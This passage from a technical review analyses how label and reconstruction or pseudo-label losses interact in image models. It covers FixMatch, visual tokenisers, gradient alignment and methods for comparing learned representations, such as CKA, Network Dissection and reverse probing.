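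"Uninformative" in the title is too strong, since random guessing would give 0.5% accuracy. The comparison also matches the sets by variance, not size. Variance in natural images falls off so fast that the top set probably contains far fewer directions than the bottom one. For a code of limited size, it is more relevant to ask how much label information each additional direction adds.

Balestriero and LeCun measure the share of the label structure that the k highest-variance directions capture. For images without backgrounds, this share was already high when k was about 20% of the number of pixels. It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes. On TinyImagenet it grew only in proportion to k, as it would on average for randomly chosen directions. High-variance directions there seem no better than others for predicting the label, but not necessarily worse. The small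 greyscale images in most of Rathjens and Wiskott's experiments have plain backgrounds, so they are a favourable case for mixing the two losses.

The measure comes from a linear model trained on a weighted sum of the two losses. The model's best code ranges from the least-squares solution, when only the label loss counts, to principal component analysis, when only the reconstruction loss counts. The abrupt switch in the two-coordinate example is a special case that arises because the label there lies exactly along one direction of the input. When the label depends on several directions with different variances, the best code can change gradually as λ rises, which is closer to the smooth curves that Rathjens and Wiskott measured.

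The length of training also affects what the code contains. Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders learned the highest-variance directions in the data first and the lowest-variance ones far more slowly. Reconstructions can therefore look good well before the code contains the details a classifier needs.

Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, that differed only in whether a classification head also trained the encoder. Adding the head left the reconstruction error unchanged on both training and test images, yet accuracy at the same error could range from 50% to almost 90%. Rathjens and Wiskott did find a trade-off, but in their experiments too, reconstruction barely worsened when the code was large and the labelled loss had a small weight. Balestriero and LeCun likewise expect the two losses to be compatible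 only if the code is large enough for the image's resolution and background.

*A Pitfall of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (Alberti, Seuret and colleagues, 2017), an earlier and much smaller study, questioned reconstruction error as a guide to useful features. It tested ten small convolutional autoencoders on six datasets, three of digits and objects and three of historical manuscripts, by training classifiers on the frozen codes. The paper concludes that reconstruction error and accuracy are uncorrelated. Its results support this for linear classifiers, where most correlations were weak or not significant and their signs varied. With a three-layer classifier, however, lower Euclidean error was correlated with higher accuracy on all six datasets, significantly on four. Codes with better reconstruction may well have held more useful information, but in a form that linear classifiers could not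 use.

Alberti and colleagues then adjusted the encoders to predict labels and retrained the decoders. Reconstruction got clearly worse on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, but only slightly worse on MNIST. On a manuscript page, the network no longer reproduced the stains. The training moved in stages from λ = 1 to λ = 0, but the loss of detail resembles what Rathjens and Wiskott saw across jointly trained networks.

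*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) takes a more favourable view of reconstruction in models trained without labels. It argues that reconstruction can sharpen the encoding of real signals when the network's capacity and built-in assumptions suit the data, although it accepts that reconstruction can also fill a code with nuisance variation. It adds that a code can work well for classification but poorly for forecasting or planning, a caution that applies to all the accuracy figures above.

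### Masking as a substitute for labels

Hiding parts of the input changes what a reconstruction loss rewards, so it might bring out class information without labels. Rathjens and Wiskott hid 66% of the patches from their transformers and trained the encoders at λ = 1. One version reconstructed only the hidden patches, and the other reconstructed the whole image. Both were more accurate than the version trained on reconstruction without masking, and the one that reconstructed only the hidden patches was the more accurate of the two. But an unmasked network with λ = 0.99 was more accurate than either. It also reconstructed better than the whole-image version, the only masked version for which this comparison makes sense.

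The 1% is again only a nominal weight. The design also disadvantages the masked codes somewhat, because the head received only the average of the patch vectors while the decoder received all of them. Rathjens and Wiskott expect that connecting the head to every patch would improve accuracy. They also did not train the encoder on labels, whereas the masked autoencoders that inspired the test are usually most accurate after fine-tuning on labels.

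Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis gives one reason why masking is an unreliable substitute for a labelled loss. Masking made the features learned for reconstruction more useful for classifying CIFAR-100, but nearly every form of masking made them less useful for classifying a set of Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification were already well aligned. The best size for the hidden patches also differed between datasets. Choosing a good mask therefore requires some knowledge of the later task, which a labelled loss supplies directly. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels had no effect in this model, whatever the labels.

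### When reconstruction helped classification

Berkhahn, Keys and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Variational Autoencoders with Sparse Labels*, report that the supervised and unsupervised objectives each helped the other. They added a classification layer to the encoder of a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a small region of possible codes and adds a penalty when these regions depart from a standard distribution. Both losses had equal nominal weight, so λ is 0.5. With all 60,000 MNIST labels, the fully connected version reached 98.55% accuracy, against 98.14% for the same classifier without a decoder. The convolutional versions reached 99.16% and 99.04%, with almost overlapping error bars. The classification loss on test images fell by more, from 0.131 to 0.062 in the fully connected case, so the decoder mainly improved the predicted probabilities.

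Berkhahn and colleagues think the decoder acts as a regulariser, discouraging the classifier from overfitting the training set. Two differences may explain why Rathjens and Wiskott saw no such gain. Rathjens and Wiskott evaluated each run at its best-performing epoch, which can remove much of the harm from overfitting and therefore much of a regulariser's benefit. Berkhahn and colleagues' decoder also receives the predicted class as a separate input, which reduces the need to represent the class in the rest of the code.

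The evidence that labels help the unsupervised task is less convincing. Berkhahn and colleagues trained the model on nine digits and used its reconstruction score to detect the tenth. Labels improved detection for nine of the ten choices of missing digit, by about 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the missing digit was 1, labels lowered the detection score from 0.47 to 0.095, so the model nearly always rated a 1 as more normal than the digits it had trained on. Averaged over all ten digits, labels made almost no difference.

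A regulariser should matter less as the data grow, and one large study is consistent with this. Earlier work reported gains from combining masked reconstruction or similar losses with learning from image captions, but on fewer than 20 million examples. Weers, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale*, tested the combination on more than 100 million examples and found no benefit from adding masked autoencoding. This is a mixed objective even though it has no class labels, because the captions come from outside the image.

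### Joint and alternating training

Training can also alternate between the two losses instead of adding them. *Variational Autoencoders For Semi-Supervised Deep Metric Learning* tested this on MNIST and OrganAMNIST, a set of medical scans of organs. The labelled loss moved codes of the same class together and codes of different classes apart. Training used this loss for one epoch (a full pass through the data) and an unlabelled loss for the next. When the unlabelled loss came from a variational autoencoder, classifiers trained on the resulting codes did no better than guessing. A model trained with both losses in every epoch did better than the variational autoencoder alone, especially with small codes, but it was unclear whether it did better than a model trained with only the labelled loss.

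The comparison is imperfect because the joint model's results come from fully labelled MNIST and its unlabelled loss never converged. With an ordinary autoencoder, alternation beat the labelled loss alone when 6 or 60 images were labelled, but did worse with 6,000. A plain autoencoder trained without labels shows the same pattern, so there is little sign that the network combined the two sources of information. Rathjens and Wiskott also report, without giving figures, that training the encoder, decoder and head in parallel gave the best accuracy and reconstruction.

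An analyst studying a network trained by alternating long epochs of labelled and unlabelled loss may see the effect of the last epoch more than the effect of λ. Suppose a shared parameter u has labelled loss (u − 1)² and unlabelled loss (u + 1)². An equal mixture of the two is minimized at u = 0. Alternating between them in long epochs instead swings u between values near 1 and near −1, so its final value depends mostly on which loss came last. Switching after every small step would approximate training on the mixture.

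### Larger image models

The closest recent experiments at a larger scale are on visual tokenisers, networks that turn an image into a sequence of discrete codes for a language model to read and generate. Tokenisers need a reconstruction loss so that a decoder can rebuild the image, and a semantic loss so that the codes convey what is in it. The semantic target is usually a caption, or the features of another encoder that learned from captions. These experiments test the trade-off between the two losses, but they mainly vary where in the network each loss acts and do not repeat the sweep over the weight λ.

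*DualToken* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from SigLIP, an image encoder trained on captions, and added a reconstruction loss and a semantic loss that kept the deep features close to their original values. In the table, zero-shot accuracy measures how well the model classifies images by matching them to class names, without training on the classes. rFID compares the statistics of original and reconstructed images, and lower is better.

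| Losses and the layers they act on | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder with discrete codes) | 82.4 | – |
| Reconstruction on layer 26 | – | 0.27 |
| Both on layer 26 | 72.3 | 3.86 |
| Reconstruction on layer 6, semantic on layer 26 | 82.0 | 0.25 |

Putting both losses on one layer lowered accuracy by about ten points and made reconstruction far worse. *MUSE* (2026) reports a similar decline in reconstruction quality in a different tokeniser, where adding a semantic loss raised rFID from 0.79 to 1.88. The gradients of the two losses in its shared network had an average cosine of −0.15, so they were mildly opposed. For the reasons given earlier, this alone does not establish that the optima differ.

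Balancing the weights can reduce the damage. In *QLIP*, Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained on a billion image-caption pairs and found that the gradients of the two losses differed by several orders of magnitude. They first trained a model on each loss alone, then set each weight in inverse proportion to that model's final loss. For example, if the caption loss ended at 2 and the pixel error at 0.01, reconstruction would get 200 times the weight and λ would be 0.995. With this rule, they lost only a little performance on either task, and they conclude that the objectives "do not need to be at odds".

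Researchers disagree about whether the remaining conflict is inherent. *WinTok* (2026) attributes it to using one set of tokens for both purposes, and adds separate semantic tokens. The survey *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026) reports the opposite view for the tokeniser UniTok, which enlarges its discrete codes on the grounds that the tasks do not conflict but the codes can express too little. *RecTok* (2025) also reports that codes with more dimensions improved both reconstruction and semantic quality, though they still separated classes less well than specialised encoders. These results favour the capacity explanation that Rathjens and Wiskott proposed for small images. The comparison by Song and colleagues cannot settle the question, because their better design both separates the losses and adds capacity by giving each loss its own set of codes.

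## Experiments with pseudo-labels and consistency losses

A pseudo-label is the network's prediction of the class, so unlike a reconstruction target, it can be wrong. Using pseudo-labels makes the unlabelled loss more like the labelled one, but it also means the network trains on its wrong predictions. Most of the experiments below use FixMatch or a closely related method.

### One training step of FixMatch

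Each step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. Sohn and colleagues make a weak copy of each unlabelled image by shifting it by up to 12.5% and, half of the time, flipping it. The network's prediction on this copy supplies the pseudo-label. If the prediction passes the threshold of 0.95, the network trains on a strong copy, made by applying random distortions, such as rotating the image or inverting its bright pixels, and blanking out a square. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the pseudo-label on the strong copy.

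Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the weak copy and 0.40 on the strong one. The loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92, and a gradient descent step raises the cat score on the strong copy.

FixMatch needed one copy to be weakly distorted and the other strongly distorted. With this setup, it had an error rate of 4.84% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. When Sohn and colleagues distorted both copies strongly, training diverged early. When they distorted both weakly, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above chance.

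### Shared invariances and amplified errors

A decoder needs an object's position and brightness to rebuild the image, so a reconstruction loss encourages the code to keep them. FixMatch's unlabelled loss penalises the network if changing them changes the predicted class. Predicting the label doesn't require them either, so the labelled and unlabelled losses favour the same invariances, provided that the alterations preserve the class. People have to judge this from their knowledge of the task. Sohn and colleagues flip images in every dataset except SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, where a mirrored digit is often no longer the same digit. The invariance applies to the prediction and not directly to the code, which can still hold an object's position if the classification head ignores it.

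The calculation for the cat would be the same if the photograph showed a dog, and each step would then make the network more confident in its mistake. This is called confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that simple pseudo-labelling overfits to wrong pseudo-labels, and that blending pairs of training images and guaranteeing a minimum number of labelled images in each batch reduced the problem. *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) points out that consistency training can reinforce the bias, because the altered copies inherit the wrong label. According to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), the bias is worse with fewer labels and may arise mostly early in training.

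The result of pseudo-label training can depend on which images have labels. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class. Median accuracy was 78% when the ten images were highly typical of their classes, and 10%, or chance level, when they were outliers. The losses, the mixing weight λ and the other settings were identical, so one can infer little from λ about what a pseudo-label model has learned without also knowing how accurate its early pseudo-labels were.

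### Adding a self-supervised task to a classifier

A target computed from the input avoids the problem of wrong guesses. In *S4L*, Zhai, Oliver and colleagues (2019) added a task with such a target to an ImageNet classifier. In one version, they rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a second head to predict the angle. In the other, called exemplar, they made eight altered copies of each image and trained the encoder to give copies of the same image similar codes and copies of different images different codes. Equal weights on the labelled and unlabelled losses (λ = 0.5) worked best, though not by much. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable.

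| Training | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled loss only | 80.43 | 48.43 |
| Pseudo-labels, in a second round of training | 82.41 | 51.56 |
| Rotation, then fine-tuning on labels | 78.53 | 45.11 |
| Rotation and labels jointly | 83.82 | 53.37 |
| Exemplar, then fine-tuning on labels | 81.01 | 44.90 |
| Exemplar and labels jointly | 83.72 | 47.02 |

Joint training beat staged training in all four comparisons. But with 1% of the labels, the joint exemplar model did slightly worse than the model trained on labels alone, so a target that is always correct doesn't guarantee an improvement.

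Rotation prediction also requires the representation to encode orientation, which classification does not need. Zhai and colleagues applied the classification loss to all four rotated copies of each image, which improved accuracy by almost one percentage point. The class head therefore had to ignore orientation, while the rotation head depended on it. A representation with enough capacity can support both heads, but an attribution for the class prediction would then miss the orientation information.

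To test the codes on other data, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to recognise scenes in Places205. With codes from joint training (λ = 0.5), the classifier reached its final accuracy within a few epochs, whereas with codes from rotation prediction alone (λ = 1) it was still improving after hundreds. Training with labels seems to have made the codes easier to separate, even for classes that the labels did not cover. The comparison did not include an encoder trained on labels alone, so we cannot tell from it what the rotation task added. *DoubleMatch* (2022) later extended FixMatch with a self-supervised loss.

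### Which features each kind of training learns

Unlike a rotation task, pseudo-labels can teach a model to link a class to a feature it did not learn from the labelled images. In *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that pseudo-labels can do this in a three-layer convolutional network, under strong assumptions about the data. In their setup, every class has two features, such as a car's wheels and headlights, and either is enough to identify it. Most images contain both features, and a small share contain only one. Unlabelled images vastly outnumber labelled ones. The weak alteration leaves the image unchanged, while the strong one sometimes erases one of the two features but never both.

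They measure how well the network has learned a feature by

Φ = Σ max(0, ⟨w, v⟩)

where v is the feature's direction and the sum runs over the filters w that belong to the class. With supervised training, Φ grows large for one feature of each class and stays near zero for the other. Once the network recognises cars by their wheels, it already classifies nearly all the labelled cars correctly, so little gradient remains to teach it about headlights. Random initial weights influence which feature it learns.

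FixMatch begins in the same way, because few predictions pass the threshold at first. Later, the network classifies an unlabelled image of a car with wheels and headlights as "car" with high confidence because of the wheels. The strong alteration erases the wheels in some copies. The target is still "car", but only the headlights remain, so the loss is large and the network has to learn to use them. By the end of training, Φ is large for both features.

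If this account is right, the second feature depends on both losses. The network first learned the class from labels, using the first feature, and then learned to associate the second feature with that class through the unlabelled loss. Retraining at λ = 0 would stop the network from using the headlights, while retraining at λ = 1 would leave no classes for either feature to indicate.

The theorem explains less of FixMatch's advantage over supervised training than the paper's title suggests. In the theorem, supervised training misclassifies about half of the images that have only one feature and none of the others. If 1% of images have only one feature, its total error is about 0.5%, and the proof assumes that the share of such images shrinks as the number of classes grows. In the experiments, with 400 labels on CIFAR-100, supervised training reached 11.5% accuracy and FixMatch 55.2%. Most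 of that gap must come from the shortage of labels, which leaves the supervised network unable to recognise even ordinary images. The proof also sets the confidence threshold so high that the pseudo-labels it relies on are correct, so it does not cover confirmation bias.

Li and colleagues checked the account with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that highlights the image regions that raise a class score. In a CIFAR-100 image of a bicycle, it highlighted the front wheel for the supervised network and both wheels for the FixMatch network. But the evidence is only a handful of pictures, and a bicycle's wheels look alike, so one wheel detector could respond to both, whereas the theorem requires the two features to be perpendicular.

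Li and colleagues ran a better test by replacing the randomly placed blank square with one centred on the region that Grad-CAM highlights, which removes what the network already uses. On CIFAR-100 images, 32 pixels wide, this raised accuracy from 48.7% to 52.7% with squares 4 pixels wide. With 16-pixel squares, which often cover the object even when placed at random, the gain was only about half a point. Both results fit the account. On ImageNet, where the object usually fills less of the picture, targeted erasing added 1.4 points.

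FixMatch also helped when the "unlabelled" images were the labelled ones with their labels removed. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, accuracy with 250 images rose from 44.1% to 64.7%. No new images were involved, so the strong alterations probably account for much of the gain. The supervised baseline omits the unlabelled loss, so it never trains on strongly altered images. If the theory is right, a network should also learn to recognise headlights from labelled cars whose wheels have been erased. Training a supervised network on strongly altered images would show how much of the effect depends on pseudo-labels.

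### Foreign images in the unlabelled pool

Real-world unlabelled images may belong to none of the classes. Chen, Fu and colleagues (*C-Score*, 2026; not the group behind *Perfectly Balanced*) tested how such images affect training in about 620 runs. Most runs used 40 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, plus up to 50,000 images from elsewhere. The team compared FixMatch with three related methods: FlexMatch, which adjusts the threshold for each class; SoftMatch, which gives uncertain images less weight instead of discarding them; and DS3L, which weights images by their similarity to the class centres.

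Three of their measures are meant to detect damage that accuracy misses. For class concentration, they average the predicted probabilities over a batch of unlabelled images. With p̄ for the average probability of a class and K for the number of classes, the measure is

Σ p̄·ln(K·p̄)

It is 0 if the network uses all classes equally and ln K (about 2.30 for ten classes) if the network puts every image in one class. Semantic drift is the distance between the mean class scores (logits) of a class's labelled images and those of its confidently pseudo-labelled images, averaged over classes. Gradient alignment is the cosine between the gradients of the labelled and unlabelled losses, computed only for the last layer.

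When SVHN made up half of the pool, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 70.5%, while class concentration rose from 0.143 to 0.552. Chen and colleagues call this accuracy masking, meaning that the network's accuracy barely changes although its internal state has deteriorated. The table shows the same comparison for the other sources, with accuracy in per cent and class concentration abbreviated as "conc."

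| Foreign half of the pool | FixMatch accuracy | FixMatch conc. | FlexMatch accuracy | FlexMatch conc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 0.143 | 79.2 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5 | 0.229 | 64.3 | 0.052 |
| STL-10 | 63.4 | 0.151 | 68.4 | 0.059 |
| SVHN | 70.5 | 0.552 | 69.4 | 0.285 |
| MNIST | 67.8 | 0.495 | 70.5 | 0.224 |
| Gaussian noise | 69.0 | 0.482 | 71.0 | 0.350 |

Outside FixMatch's SVHN row, there is little sign that accuracy hides the problem. FlexMatch lost at least 8 points of accuracy with every source in the table, including 9.8 with SVHN, so accuracy alone would have revealed the problem. Across the FlexMatch rows, accuracy mostly fell less when concentration was higher, and the largest loss, 14.9 points with CIFAR-100, came with the smallest rise in concentration. For FixMatch, accuracy fell 8 points with STL-10, while concentration was almost unchanged.

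One reason is that the measure covers the whole unlabelled batch, including the foreign images. A network could classify the CIFAR-10 half of the pool perfectly, with all ten classes equally common, but put every house number in the same class. That class would then have an average probability of 0.55 and the others 0.05 each, which gives a concentration of 0.63. If the house numbers were split evenly between two classes, it would be 0.38. The measured 0.552 lies between these values, so a network that classifies CIFAR-10 perfectly could have produced it. House numbers look somewhat alike and may well end up in one or two classes, whereas CIFAR-100 photographs resemble many different classes.

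Semantic drift compares the unlabelled images with the labelled ones. In the SVHN case, it rose only from 0.129 to 0.131. These distances are small, since an image passes a threshold of 0.95 only if its largest logit exceeds every other by at least 2.9. But the measure leaves out every image below the threshold, and because logits are outputs of the head, they would not reflect a change in the code that the head ignores.

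The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Standard deviations over five random seeds were mostly between 2 and 6 points, so neither FixMatch's 0.8-point drop with SVHN nor its 3.2-point gain when SVHN was only 10% of the pool is distinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues report the best test accuracy from any point in training but average the other measures over the last ten epochs. If accuracy peaked and then fell as concentration rose, reporting the best value would hide the fall.

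The larger drops in accuracy are probably real, but few foreign images seem to have contributed to the unlabelled loss. When they made up half of the pool, they passed the threshold in FixMatch and FlexMatch at only about 1 to 3% of the rate of CIFAR-10 images. Part of the drop may have occurred because they displaced CIFAR-10 images. The batch size was fixed, so if batches drew evenly from the enlarged pool, only about 224 of the 448 unlabelled images in each came from CIFAR-10. Training was also short, at 51,200 steps, compared with roughly a million for Sohn and colleagues, whose FixMatch reached 86 to 89% with 40 labels. Halving the number of useful images in an unfinished run could lower accuracy even without harmful pseudo-labels. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, though, because SVHN displaced as many images as CIFAR-100 and hardly affected FixMatch.

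With CIFAR-100 as the main task, 400 labels and SVHN as half of the pool, concentration rose from 0.161 to 1.430. Putting all the SVHN images in one of the hundred classes would give 1.64. Accuracy fell from 43.2% to 39.2%. Chen and colleagues describe this as largely stable, but the standard deviations were only a little over one point, so the loss is visible from accuracy alone.

### Do the labelled and pseudo-label gradients oppose each other?

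Gradient alignment stayed between −0.001 and 0.002 in every setting that Chen and colleagues report, including those in which accuracy collapsed. They therefore observed no opposition between the gradients of the two losses, but this is weak evidence that the losses are compatible. The figures cover one layer at the end of training, when the network has probably memorised its 40 labelled images and the gradient from those images is close to zero. If both gradients are tiny, the small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero also pulls the result towards zero. Averaging over many batches can also cancel positive and negative values.

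*Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did find opposed gradients in a related set-up. Kang and colleagues trained a small network on a few labels and on CLIP's predictions for both labelled and unlabelled images. In this report's terms, both losses are labelled, because CLIP's predictions come from outside the network and the input. Suppose the label gives cat and dog probabilities of (1, 0), CLIP gives (0.6, 0.4) and the network currently predicts (0.8, 0.2). The label pushes the cat score up and CLIP pushes it down by the same amount. Kang and colleagues proved that the gradients conflict whenever the network's prediction lies between two different targets for the same image, as it does here. Averaged over ten datasets, the cosine between the two gradients became negative during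 training, both in the head and in the layers below it.

Giving each loss its own head kept the cosine in the shared layers positive. On ImageNet with 16 labelled images per class, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.7%. Much of the conflict therefore came from training one head to fit two different targets.

The same formula applies to pseudo-labels. A correct pseudo-label matches the true label and creates no conflict of this kind, while a wrong one puts the two targets as far apart as they can be. But training doesn't include the true label of an unlabelled image, so there is no gradient from that label with which to measure the conflict. The labelled gradient in *C-Score* comes from other images. The gradient from an unlabelled dog image with a correct pseudo-label can oppose the gradient from a labelled cat image because the classes compete for probability, so a last-layer cosine mixes this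 competition with the effect of wrong labels.

*Generalized Semi-Supervised Learning via Self-Supervised Feature Adaptation* (2024) uses a self-supervised task to adapt a model's features. It reports a positive correlation between the method's gain in accuracy and the inner product of the gradients from the main and self-supervised tasks. Gradient alignment may therefore help in choosing an auxiliary task, but it does not measure how much the unlabelled data contribute. In *Semi-Supervised Learning by Label Gradient Alignment*, Jackson and Schulman (2019) optimised alignment directly by assigning labels to the unlabelled images and adjusting them until the resulting gradient, over all of the network's parameters, resembled the gradient from the labelled images. They proved that for convex losses, such as that of linear regression, if the gradients can match exactly, training can converge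 only to a minimum of the labelled loss alone. In their linear example, the unlabelled data affected only the order of learning, speeding it up in the directions in which those data varied most. The benefit therefore depended on stopping early, because a model trained to convergence would have perfectly matched gradients but a solution to which the unlabelled data contributed nothing.

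## Comparisons of networks trained with and without labels

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained networks in order to compare losses. Other researchers compare the internals of existing networks, some trained with labels and some without. Almost all of these networks have a λ of 0 or 1, so anything inferred from them about a mixture is a prediction.

### The same architecture with and without labels

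In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained six copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Three learned from class labels, and three used SimCLR, a contrastive method. The team compared the networks' layers with linear CKA.

A ResNet is a chain of blocks, each of which computes an update and adds it to its input. At matching depths, networks trained with and without labels had similar running sums until the last group of blocks. Their updates were similar only in the earliest layers, where both losses may lead to the same simple edge filters. Both findings can hold if each update is small compared with the sum. A block-by-block explanation could therefore differ between two networks with similar representations.

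In the last group of blocks, the sums diverged quickly. To see what each network was fitting there, Grigg and colleagues measured the CKA between the codes and the class labels. This CKA rose with depth in both networks, as did the accuracy of linear probes, but the CKA rose much faster at the end of the supervised network. They also made two altered copies of the test set and compared each network's codes for them. In the contrastive network, the two sets of codes became more alike with depth, especially in the last few layers. Learning to ignore the alterations had therefore also brought out the classes. In the supervised network, the two sets became less alike until a small recovery at the end, so learning the classes had not made it insensitive to the alterations.

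The first half of this result also holds for a different loss, VICReg. In the network that Ben-Shaul and colleagues trained with it on CIFAR-100, linear probes for the classes and for broader categories improved with depth. The second half is less certain. SimCLR training ran for 1,300 epochs with strong alterations, while supervised training ran for 300 with weaker ones, and the team tested each network on the kind of alterations used in its training. The supervised network's failure is more convincing because its test was easier, but it might have learned to ignore strong alterations if its training had included them.

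If these results carry over to a network trained on both losses, changing λ would mostly affect the last shared layers. Adding a contrastive loss to a classifier would also change its representations more than adding labels to a contrastive network, because the contrastive network already captures much of the class structure. Grigg and colleagues did not train a mixed network, so they did not test either prediction. CKA could also miss middle-layer differences along low-variance directions. Comparing networks that were each trained on only one of the losses cannot reveal features that need both, such as the second feature in the theory of FixMatch.

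### Matching single units to named concepts

CKA measures how alike two codes are, but does not identify what they contain. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tried to do this for single units. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations and marks the regions above that level. It then compares these regions with each concept:

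IoU = (pixels in both the region and the concept) / (pixels in either)

The pixel counts for the intersection and the union both cover the whole collection. A unit is a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts with a detector. This threshold is lenient. For example, if a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000 and the overlap is 200, the IoU is 200/3,800, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though four-fifths of its active pixels are not on dogs. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the scores but not the order of the networks.

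*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, examined 12 self-supervised networks. Their training tasks included solving image jigsaw puzzles, colouring grey images and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. All but one used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, or a similar network. An AlexNet trained on scene labels had the largest number of distinct detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colouring network, which receives only grey images, had almost no colour detectors, while the sound network had some object detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts that the training task requires.

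Other results in the same paper make it harder to attribute the gap between textures and objects to labels alone. When people judged the method's descriptions of units in the last convolutional layer of a supervised AlexNet, 75% of their votes on object units were favourable but only 39% of those on texture units were, so the count of texture detectors is less reliable than the count of object detectors. A supervised AlexNet trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard version. Self-supervision seemed to cause the same shift, yet removing dropout lowered accuracy only from about 50.0% to 49.2%. The self-supervised networks came from many research groups with their own data and training settings, and these differences could account for part of the gap.

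### Predicting clusters from concepts

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, looked at whole codes instead of units. An ordinary probe predicts a concept from the code. Their method first sorts the codes into clusters, then trains a linear model to predict an image's cluster from a list of the concepts in the image. The score is the information that the concepts give about the cluster,

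I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a code forms four equally common clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The uncertainty about the cluster is ln 4, or 1.39. If the concept list includes colour and shape, no uncertainty remains and the score is 1.39. If it includes only shape, two clusters are still possible, the remaining uncertainty is ln 2 and the score is 0.69. The code loses points when it groups images in a way that the available concepts do not describe.

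Laina and colleagues applied this to 1,000 clusters of ImageNet training images. The concepts were the 1,000 ImageNet classes plus other objects, scenes, materials and textures that supervised classifiers had recognised in the images. The table gives some of the scores, normalised to a maximum of 100, next to the accuracy of ordinary linear probes. MoCo is a family of contrastive methods, and DINO trains a network to match the outputs of a running average of itself.

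| Network | Training | Linear probe accuracy (%) | Reverse probing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v1 | 60.60 | 55.94 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.30 | 68.73 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | 74.60 | 71.45 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | – | 83.20 |
| Vision transformer | MoCo-v3 | 76.70 | 79.06 |
| Vision transformer | DINO | 78.20 | 81.46 |
| Vision transformer | Class labels | – | 94.36 |

The supervised networks score high partly because the concept list included the ImageNet classes they were trained to predict, and the clusters came from training images. If neural collapse were complete, the 1,000 clusters could match the 1,000 classes exactly, giving a perfect score to a representation that encodes only the class.

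Laina and colleagues tested for concepts beyond the ImageNet classes by starting with the ImageNet labels alone and adding one group of concepts at a time. The score for MoCo-v1 was 47.70 with the labels alone and rose by 2.73 with other objects, 2.92 with scenes and 2.93 with materials. They conclude that all the methods capture concepts well beyond the ImageNet labels. In one example, two clusters from MoCo-v2 both contained French horns, and the presence of a person helped to distinguish them.

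But for MoCo-v3, the labels alone gave 67.69, and the same three groups added only 1.51, 0.32 and 0.21. Adding textures lowered the score by 0.36, probably because of errors in the linear model, since extra knowledge about an image can't reduce the true information. The other gains may therefore also be slightly too low. Even so, the best of these contrastive networks mostly grouped images by something close to the ImageNet classes, without having seen the labels.

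### Why the two measures can disagree

Network Dissection's results depend on which direction in the representation each unit corresponds to. Bau and colleagues showed this by applying a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of a supervised AlexNet. The number of distinct detectors fell by 80%, although the rotated representation contains the same information and a later layer can undo the rotation.

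Rotating a code would not change its reverse probing score, because rotation does not change the distances that determine the clusters. In a two-unit code with dogs at (1, 0) and cars at (0, 1), each unit detects one class. Rotating the code by 45 degrees moves dogs to (0.71, 0.71) and cars to (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit now has the same value for both and detects neither, but the two clusters are as far apart as before.

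A linear head or decoder can work equally well with a rotated code, so the losses may do little to align concepts with units. Other parts of training can affect the alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in a supervised AlexNet while accuracy rose slightly, to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes the axes easier to rotate. A change in the number of detectors between two values of λ would therefore not show that the code had gained or lost concepts.

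The methods also test different things. A unit that responds to wheels in any part of any image can be a good detector yet may have little effect on how whole images cluster. Reverse probing can recognise a cluster of red apples even when no unit represents "red" or "apple". The networks differed too. The 2017 comparison mostly covered AlexNets trained on puzzle-like tasks, while the 2022 comparison included much stronger contrastive networks. The poor results for self-supervision in 2017 therefore do not contradict the better results in 2022.

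### Sparse autoencoders on recent models

Sparse autoencoders can represent a feature as any direction in a network's activation space, so a feature need not correspond to a single unit. Recent comparisons apply them to encoders from the same small set. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with captions, and the usual supervised example is a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify ImageNet.

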